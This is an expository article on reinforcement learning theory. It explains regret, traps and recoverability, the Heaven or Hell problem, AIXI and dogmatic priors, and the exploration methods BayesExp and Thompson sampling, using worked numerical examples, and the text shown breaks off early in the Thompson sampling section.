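# Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learners and unrecoverable mistakes during exploration

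## Learning agents, regret and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent has to take an action to find out what it does, and some actions destroy the agent or permanently shut it out of rewards it could have had. Most of the theory excludes such actions by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. A smaller body of work drops that assumption. Its central result comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), who considered agents that are certain to become optimal in the long run in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, they proved that, under one assumption about the environment the agent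 is actually in, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

### Actions, rewards and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, given the history. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment and $\nu$ for any candidate.

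These definitions allow very odd worlds. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent observes nothing and gets no reward unless its action is the word "prime" or "composite", whichever correctly describes the number of the current time step. The generality also has a practical motive, because AI agents increasingly work in settings where the usual simplifying assumptions fail, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Learning doesn't need a separate definition, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. One fixed policy can therefore explore while the history is short and act on the results once it is long.

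The value of a policy is its expected future reward from a given history, with later rewards counting for less. Under geometric discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expectation when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the sum so that reward 1 forever has value 1 and reward 0 forever has value 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten steps of reward 0 followed by reward 1 forever has value $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The weights restart at the present step. If they ran from the agent's first step, the value of every policy would shrink to zero over time, and any two policies would eventually look equally good. The optimal value, $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$,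 is the highest value that any policy can reach from the history $h_{<t}$.

Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below some small fraction of the total, so that later rewards barely affect the agent's choices. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a fraction of 1 per cent, the horizon is 459 steps, however old the agent is. Other discount schedules let the horizon lengthen with age. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) wanted to allow for this, partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older and partly because the horizon's length determines which kinds of optimality an agent can achieve.

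### Exploration and belief

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers. In a version that Cohen and colleagues describe, pulling one lever (action 1) gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and pulling the other (action 0) gives the same reward with probability 1/3. An agent that knew these odds would always take action 1, but an agent that has to learn them must split its time between exploring (pulling levers to learn the odds) and exploiting (pulling the lever that looks better).

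Suppose the agent tries each lever once, then always pulls the one that paid more, choosing at random if they tied. With probability 1/3 it settles on the wrong lever, and it then loses an average of 1/3 of a unit per step. Overall, its expected loss over 1,000 steps is about 111 units. This shortfall against the best policy is called regret, and here it grows in proportion to time.

To do better, the agent must keep exploring, but less and less often. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a policy that pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On the bandit above, an agent following this policy would lose about 3.3 units in 1,000 steps and only about 6.7 in a million. This regret is sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step approaches zero. Theorists usually call a class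 of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them.

Many agents in this literature learn by Bayesian updating over a list of candidate environments. Each candidate carries a weight for how plausible the agent takes it to be. After each step the agent multiplies every weight by the probability that the candidate gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Take a list of two: the bandit above, and its twin with the levers swapped, each starting at 1/2. The agent pulls lever 1 and gets paid. The weights become 2/3 and 1/3. A second payment moves them to 4/5 and 1/5, and a failure on the third pull brings them back to 2/3 and 1/3. In symbols, the new weight is

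$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\xi(h_{<t})}, \qquad \xi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(h_{<t}),$$

where $\nu(h_{<t})$ is the probability that candidate $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken. The list can be infinite, provided the starting weights have a finite sum. But it has to contain the true environment, since no amount of evidence can raise a weight that began at zero.

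### Why the usual guarantees need recoverability

Most theory concerns a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to recover from a mistake in an MDP by its diameter $D$, the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Their algorithm's regret after $T$ steps, in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the regret per step goes to zero. They also showed that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in every such MDP.

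The regret bound depends on the diameter $D$ because it limits the loss from a bad experiment. An unfamiliar action may take the learner into a poor region of the MDP, but the learner can get back in about $D$ steps, so it loses about $D$ units of reward. If the number of experiments grows slowly enough, so does the total loss. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) similarly traces most regret guarantees to a limit on how much any one action can lose, which lets an algorithm ignore risk and try everything.

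A trap, meaning any situation from which the agent can never get back to the rewards it could have had, removes that limit. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap in an MDP as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly with time. Even a state that gives a reward of 0.5 forever is a trap if the agent could have had 0.9, because the agent loses 0.4 at every later step. If the MDP contains a trap, $D$ is infinite and the bound above is vacuous.

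Theorists therefore assume recoverability. The most common form is a finite diameter, and MDPs that have one are called communicating. Cohen and colleagues use the word "ergodic" for much the same condition, while Auer and colleagues reserve it for a stricter condition, in which every policy eventually visits every state. For environments that are not MDPs, Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the value this agent can still obtain from step $t$ approaches, as $t$ grows, the value available to an agent that behaved optimally all along. This condition is demanding under geometric discounting, because the horizon never lengthens and so recovery has to become faster as time goes on.

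The other common device is the reset. After each episode, the experimenter puts the agent back in its starting state, which also undoes whatever the agent broke. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how much irreversible damage resets hide. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to move objects around a table, and objects that went over the edge fell out of reach. As the goals were set closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95 without resets, but stayed at zero with them. They then put a shelf just below the edge, where the arm could reach it. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in an unrecoverable state, which is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures, not the difficulty of the task.

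Shaik and Venkataraman explain the result with a short calculation. If every step carries at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of an irreversible failure, the chance of surviving $T$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, which goes to zero. At a risk of 1 per cent per step, it is below 1 per cent after 459 steps. This conclusion may not hold if the risk shrinks over time. If the risk at successive steps is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving never drops below one half. If it is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance still goes to zero, but more slowly. So an agent that explores less and less often may or may not be safe, depending on how fast the risk falls, and an agent that has to learn everything may not be able to let it fall quickly.

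### The Heaven or Hell problem

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) uses the simplest environment with a trap to show that no learner can do well in every environment. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its first choice sends it permanently to either Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, or Hell, where it is 0. Action 1 leads to Heaven in environment $\mu_1$, and action 0 does in environment $\mu_0$. The agent perceives nothing before it chooses that could tell it which environment it is in.

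Suppose the agent acts for 1,000 steps and takes action 1 with probability $q$. In $\mu_1$ its expected reward is $1000q$, so its regret is $1000(1-q)$. In $\mu_0$ its regret is $1000q$. The two regrets add up to 1,000 whatever $q$ is, so at least one of them is 500 or more. An agent that always picks action 1 has a regret of 1,000 in $\mu_0$. Choosing with a fair coin makes both regrets exactly 500, and no learner can guarantee less. Over $T$ steps the worst-case regret is at least $T/2$, so it grows linearly with time.

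The agent learns everything about its environment from its first reward, but by then it can no longer change its choice. If it could choose again at every step, it would try either action, switch if it got 0, and never lose more than one unit of reward in total. The two versions are equally easy to learn, so ignorance alone does not explain the agent's loss in the original.

More computing power would not help, and neither would Bayesian updating, since the agent has no evidence to update on before it chooses. With equal weights on $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, both actions have an expected value of 1/2. An agent that starts with weight 0.9 on $\mu_1$ will take action 1 and expect a value of 0.9. That choice is reasonable given its beliefs, but if the environment is $\mu_0$, the agent still gets nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues,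 2025) describes the general problem: an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. The paper's solution is to let the agent get outside information by asking a mentor.

Kosoy gives a variant in which the danger continues after the first choice. Action $a$ pays 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $b$ sends it to a state that pays 0 forever. The mirror-image environment swaps the two actions. In the first environment, an agent that happens to start with $a$ is already following the best policy, but it loses all future reward if it ever tries $b$. If it takes random actions at a fixed rate, as many standard algorithms do, it will eventually fall into the trap.

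### Scoring from the start and from the present position

Regret, as used so far, compares the agent with a policy that sets out from the same starting point. An agent that has spent 1,000 steps in Hell has a regret of 1,000 on this measure. One can also ask how much better the best policy would do if it took over now, from the agent's own history:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

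In Hell both terms are 0, so the shortfall is 1 just before the fatal choice and 0 at every step after it. An agent that has done about as badly as possible, judged from the start, therefore counts as optimal from the second step on, because the measure compares it only with what it could still achieve from its current position. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally".

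Hutter thought the lenient measure was fairer in some ways. It counts the wrong turn in Heaven or Hell as one bad decision instead of $T$ lost rewards, and nobody deserves much blame for a single mistake they had too little information to avoid. This argument has some merit for judging how well an agent learns, since luck then doesn't affect the score, but it is much less persuasive for deciding whether to switch the agent on. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

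Theorists use the word "regret" for both measures, so it is easy to overlook which one a result uses. Auer and colleagues compare their algorithm with the optimal policy along the optimal policy's own path, and contrast this with earlier work that made the comparison along the learner's path. Some work on episodic learning uses a similarly lenient measure. Kosoy explains that it takes the agent's behaviour in earlier episodes as given and compares the agent with the best policy only within the current episode, so an agent can enter a trap and still have sublinear regret.

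Scoring from the start is also awkward when the agent discounts rewards but the score is undiscounted. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 0.5 forever, and another to a reward of 1 for ten steps and 0 ever after. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second door has a value of about 0.65 against 0.5, so an agent with perfect knowledge of the environment takes it. After 1,000 steps it has collected 10 units where it could have had 500. Leike and colleagues note that without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have regret that grows in proportion to time.

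So no agent can guarantee that it will satisfy the stricter measure in general environments. The standard definitions of long-run optimality, strong and weak asymptotic optimality, use the lenient measure. Lattimore and Hutter, who proposed both definitions, acknowledged in the same paper that an agent would count as optimal even if it had actively pursued a policy that led it into an inescapable hell.

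## Looking for a standard of optimality when environments contain traps, 2000–2015

### AIXI and the search for an error bound

Marcus Hutter introduced the agent AIXI in 2000 and wrote a book about it in 2005. AIXI is a Bayesian agent of the kind described above, and its list of candidates contains every computable environment. Simple environments start with more weight:

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}, \qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

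Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, and $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of all the candidate environments, so $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ according to the agent's own beliefs. Adding ten bits to an environment's program divides its starting weight by about a thousand. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideal agent, and researchers are still extending it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study versions that also predict their own actions.

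The length of a program depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction. As Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, when a predictor uses a universal prior to guess the next bit of a computable sequence, its number of errors is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity. Changing the language changes that bound only by a constant.

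Hutter looked for a similar bound on the reward that AIXI loses and concluded that there could be none in general environments. One reason is Heaven or Hell, where any learner loses at least half the available reward in one of the two versions. A problem also arises without traps. Suppose that one of $N$ actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0. A learner can only try them one at a time, so in the worst case it makes $N-1$ errors. Specifying the right action among a million takes only about 20 bits, so the errors grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment. A predictor makes far fewer errors because it sees the correct bit even after a wrong guess, while an agent sees only the result of the action it took.

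### Self-optimizing policies

In 2002 Hutter took a different approach and asked when a Bayesian agent does as well as any learner could. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls a policy self-optimizing in a class of environments if its value approaches the optimal value in each of them. In the undiscounted version, the average reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps must approach the best possible average as $m$ grows. Hutter proved that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is also self-optimizing.

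The proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that does well in every environment of the class, and let $\pi_\xi$ be the Bayes-optimal policy. By definition $\pi_\xi$ has the highest average value under the weights $w$, so it also has the smallest average shortfall. No shortfall is negative, so the shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, cannot exceed the average:

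$$w(\mu)\left[V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\left[V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\right]$$

If $\tilde\pi$ comes within 0.001 of the optimum everywhere and the true environment has weight 0.01, then $\pi_\xi$ comes within 0.1. As the right-hand side goes to zero, so must the Bayesian agent's shortfall.

Hutter applied this to ergodic MDPs, here meaning MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. A simple $\tilde\pi$ takes random actions for the first $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is best according to the estimates. In a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the lifetime, and the errors in its estimates are also of the order of 1 per cent.

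With discounting, the result needs a horizon that grows without limit, as it does when the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$. Any fixed number of exploratory steps then eventually carries a negligible share of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the next ten steps always carry 65 per cent of the remaining weight, so the share given up to exploration never becomes negligible.

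The theorem does not help in the class of all computable environments, because no self-optimizing policy exists there. For undiscounted rewards, Heaven or Hell shows this. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the discounted definition is demanding in another way, because it requires convergence on every history, whoever chose the actions. An agent that took over after a million steps in which nobody had tried the good action would still have to do well.

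### Orseau's result and an agent that stops exploring

The remaining possibility was to judge AIXI's choices given the history it had itself produced. Hutter conjectured that, by this standard, AIXI would become optimal on average in every computable environment, a property that Lattimore and Hutter later named weak asymptotic optimality. There was some reason to expect this, because AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. But this convergence doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for actions AIXI doesn't take.

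Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010, and his proof applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

Cohen and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. In environment $\nu_i$, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards. Environment $\nu_\infty$ is the same except that action 1 always gives 0. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with weight 1/2 on $\nu_\infty$ and weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ on each $\nu_i$, so $\nu_0$ gets 1/4 and $\nu_1$ gets 1/12. The discount factor is 0.9.

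Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 0, keeps to it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to action 0 for good. With probability 1/4 it gets a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and then gets 1/2 forever, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The plan as a whole is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying. Early in its life, then, a Bayes-optimal agent will explore.

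Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every $\nu_i$ up to $\nu_{100}$, and the weight on $\nu_\infty$ rises to 102/103. Another try is worth 0.45 at most if $\nu_\infty$ is true, and 1 at most if it is not, so its expected value is no higher than

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

Avoiding action 1 has a value of 0.5. The agent learns nothing from taking action 0, so its beliefs don't change and it never tries action 1 again. If the true environment is $\nu_{500}$, then from step 500 onwards the agent receives 1/2 per step when it could receive 1, so its average shortfall tends to 1/2.

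This environment has no traps, and the prior isn't strange. A failed try loses half a unit of reward, and the agent could switch at any time. It stops trying because the loss is certain and a gain has become unlikely. With these numbers, the same bound rules out further tries after a single failure at step 9 or later. A more patient agent holds out for longer, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ a failure at step 99 is enough to stop it. The agent therefore fails to become optimal because of ordinary discounting and a sensible reluctance to give up reward for unlikely gains, and adding traps would only give it more reason to stop.

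### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Orseau's result left open whether some agent that was not Bayes-optimal could do better. To settle this, Lattimore and Hutter gave precise definitions in 2011. Both definitions use the shortfall from the agent's present position. Write $\delta_t$ for this shortfall at step $t$, when policy $\pi$ has produced the history by acting in environment $\nu$. In the form that Cohen and colleagues use for environments with chance in them, $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every $\nu$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

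$$\delta_t \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average shortfall:

$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_t}{t} \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The policy described earlier that pulls the worse lever of a bandit only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the weak condition in that bandit but not the strong one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its shortfall returns to about 0.033 at each of those steps, however late, which violates the strong condition. The weak condition still holds because those steps become a vanishing share of the total. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary. They could, for example, have required the number of serious errors to grow no faster than the logarithm of time,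 but they chose the weakest version that still seemed to make sense.

They then asked which policies can meet these definitions in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They proved that no policy can meet the strong version, for any computable discount function. The proof uses an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy can still play "down" occasionally, but after some step $T$ it can no longer play it for long runs, because each run would pull its value well below 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run of three is already too long. A second environment is identical except that after step $T$ the third "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The policy never plays three in a row after step $T$, so it never receives the higher reward and continues to get at most 1/2 per step. A policy that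 played "down" from then on would have a value of at least 0.81.

The argument requires a deterministic policy, because only then is there a definite step after which the long runs stop. A stochastic policy can keep a small, shrinking chance of a long run while its shortfall in value still goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that achieves strong optimality by sampling its actions. Until then, people had treated strong optimality as impossible because of the 2011 theorem.

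No deterministic policy that a computer can run is weakly optimal. For any such policy, one can write an environment that runs the policy's program to compute its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy always gets 0 when it could have had 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter did not think this made weak optimality useless, because the environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy itself and is designed specifically to defeat it, which is not usually true of the world. The exception they saw was an environment containing other learning agents, where each side may need to become ever more complex to keep up with the other.

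If the policy need not be computable, whether a weakly optimal one exists depends on the discounting. Suppose the reward at step $k$ has weight $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. The weights from step $t$ onwards then add up to $1/t$, so half of the remaining weight lies at step $2t$ or later. An environment can hide a large reward behind a run of poor actions from step $t$ to step $2t$, and this reward is worth finding. But if an agent keeps testing for such rewards, each test takes up half of all its steps so far, which keeps its average from converging. If it stops testing, it may miss the reward. No policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discount function.

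This contrasts with the 2002 result, where Hutter gave nearly the same discount function, $1/k^2$, as an example of one that allows Bayesian agents to become optimal in ergodic MDPs. In an MDP with a fixed number of states, exploration takes up a smaller fraction of a longer horizon because the amount to discover stays the same. In general environments, rewards can lie further in the future as the horizon grows, which cancels this advantage.

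Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays fixed and a weakly optimal policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter's policy keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything seen so far. At each step $t$, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$, which lasts about $\log t$ steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for only about 100 of its first million steps.

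A proof by contradiction shows why this is enough. Once the evidence rules out an environment on the list, the policy never returns to it, and the true environment is never ruled out, so the policy eventually settles on one candidate. Suppose that acting on this candidate falls short of the optimum by a fixed amount too often for the average shortfall to vanish. Then infinitely many bursts begin when there is a shortfall, and eventually every burst lasts longer than the horizon. Each such burst has the same small chance of taking exactly the actions the optimal policy would take. With probability 1, one of them eventually does, and the agent then observes something that contradicts its candidate, which is impossible if the policy had settled on that candidate.

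The bursts have to get longer, since otherwise reaching a reward could require a run of actions slightly too long for them. The actions in each burst are entirely random, and the policy doesn't check whether any might be fatal. The definition doesn't require this check, because an agent in a trap still counts as optimal.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that one defence of AIXI depends almost entirely on the choice of universal Turing machine, a choice that hardly matters for prediction. The defence is that, although AIXI can fail to become optimal in the long run, it does the best that anyone can with its beliefs, and those beliefs are reasonable because they cover every computable environment and favour simple ones.

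Pick any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\rho$ that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\rho$ pays 0 forever. They then build a new prior from the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment still has some weight in $\xi'$, so it qualifies as a universal prior, and an agent that maximizes expected reward under it is still an AIXI. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent starts out about 99 per cent sure that leaving $\pi$ means ruin. While it follows $\pi$, $\rho$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift its beliefs from one to the other. Leaving $\pi$ is therefore never worth more than

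$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.0099$$

to the agent, even if in reality it would bring a reward of 1 forever. So the agent sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Only if $\pi$ promises almost nothing does the agent risk something else, because it then has little to lose.

The dogmatic agent's belief about the trap may be correct. If the true environment is $\rho$, the dogmatic agent avoids the trap, while an agent that explores more falls into it and cannot recover. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, its observations cannot show whether the belief is true. It can find out only by deviating from $\pi$, which is the step it expects to lead to the trap.

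The environment $\rho$ can seem very artificial, since it contains a copy of the agent's whole prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof that avoids this. It pairs each candidate environment $\nu$ with a twin that behaves like $\nu$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from $\pi$. The new prior moves most of each candidate's weight to its twin. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the candidate keeps 1 per cent of its weight and the twin gets the other 99. This penalty is still arbitrary, but it no longer relies on an environment as complicated as the mixture.

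Requiring a natural programming language does not easily rule out such priors. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that each language be able to simulate an accepted reference language with only a few extra bits. The dogmatic language with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only 7. Simulating the dogmatic language in the reference language takes more, including enough bits to describe $\pi$, so limiting that number would exclude complicated dogmas. The limit would still allow a simple policy such as "do nothing", and someone would still have to choose the reference language.

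The damage also occurs in ordinary environments. Suppose an agent predicts bits and gets 1 for each correct guess, and let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ will also get a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. In a bandit, a dogmatic agent can stay forever on any lever that gives some reward. However, an agent that maximizes only the next reward does predict well, since it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". And in ergodic MDPs with an ever-growing horizon, where the 2002 theorem applies, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal whatever its prior, because these environments contain no hell and the growing horizon makes it worthwhile to check.

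### What was left of optimality

These results undermined a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior. Bayes-optimality therefore guarantees very little about an agent's performance under priors other than its own.

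In 2002 Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy such as AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result does not favour AIXI over any other policy. Suppose a rival seems to dominate a policy $\pi$, and take the first history on which the two act differently. Some computable environment leads to that history and then, as in Heaven or Hell, gives reward 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, so it does not dominate $\pi$.

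Leike and Hutter concluded that no objective and non-trivial optimality property of AIXI remained, and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. They attributed this to discounting. An agent that discounts has to start exploiting before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's biases. Extra exploration removes the dependence on the prior in the long run. By 2013 Lattimore had developed such an agent, BayesExp, whose average value converges to the optimum whatever universal Turing machine it uses.

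They considered weak asymptotic optimality the only standard they reviewed that was both attainable and non-trivial, but doubted that it was a good one. They objected to its leniency towards agents in traps and to the amount of exploration it requires. BayesExp has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

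## Agents proved to become optimal in every computable environment

### Why random exploration is not enough

A simple way to keep an agent exploring is to have it occasionally take a random action. If it does so with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores infinitely often, since $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, but the fraction of its time spent exploring approaches zero. This is enough in many MDPs. Cohen and colleagues point out that in general environments, however, the agent can miss anything that becomes visible only once every $2^t$ steps.

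Suppose that going through a door gives a reward of 1 forever and staying outside gives 1/2, but the door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, its chances of exploring at step 1,024 and all later openings add up to less than 0.2 per cent, so an agent still outside at step 1,000 will almost certainly stay there. Slower decay does not remove the problem. An agent that explores with probability $1/\log_2 t$ would eventually get through this door, but it could still miss one that opens only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on.

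The agent loses half of its reward by missing the door, but this doesn't violate weak asymptotic optimality. Under geometric discounting, the next opening is nearly always too far away to affect the optimal value, so the agent falls short only around the openings, and the fraction of steps this covers tends to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality rules this out because the shortfall returns to about 1/2 every time the door opens.

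Single random actions also fail when a reward requires two unusual actions in a row. The chance of taking both at step $t$ is about $1/t^2$ at most. These chances have a finite sum, so from some point on the agent never takes both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that, in general, an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, for an entire effective horizon at a time. The random bursts in Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 policy met this requirement for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, one burst may not be enough to refute a wrong candidate, so researchers turned to agents that use their beliefs to decide what to try.

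### BayesExp and the limited supply of information

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, explores when it expects to learn something. It measures learning by information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after some new data $h'$ and its beliefs before:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}$$

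The earlier agent has to tell a bandit from a copy with the levers swapped. When it considers both equally likely, one pull has an expected information gain of 0.057 (using natural logarithms). Once it is 99 per cent sure which one it faces, the expected gain is 0.0023, about a twenty-fifth as much.

Seeking information gain is different from seeking surprise. The toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair is unpredictable, but its information gain is zero because it leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes agents that seek improbable observations instead. Those agents explore sensibly in deterministic environments, but random noise distracts them.

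At each step, BayesExp computes the largest expected information gain that any policy can achieve over one effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step and checks again. The threshold shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually explores every lasting source of information, however small.

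Exploration becomes rare because the agent has a limited amount to learn. The entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$, measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and the agent's expected information gain over its lifetime, calculated under that prior, cannot exceed it. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, the limit is about 6.9 nats. Every exploration burst begun by step $t$ had an expected information gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$, so the agent can expect at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_t$ bursts, each lasting at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the effective horizon. In the true environment $\mu$, the expected number can be larger by a factor of at most $1/w(\mu)$.

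Lattimore's theorem requires $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ to grow more slowly than $t$. Under geometric discounting, a threshold of $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ meets this condition. Between bursts, the agent would learn little over the next horizon from following any policy. Its predictions are therefore nearly right for every policy, including those it isn't following, which is not guaranteed for AIXI.

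The theorem establishes weak asymptotic optimality in both stochastic and deterministic environments. It doesn't establish strong asymptotic optimality, because BayesExp is committed to each exploration burst it begins, and its value can drop sharply no matter how late the burst comes. Later papers often cite *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) for BayesExp, but that paper's main results are bounds on sample complexity, the number of steps at which an agent's value falls short of optimal by more than a given amount.

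### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933, and Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments in 2016. Their agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. It explores because it sometimes draws an environment in which some untested policy looks best, and it never calculates information gain.

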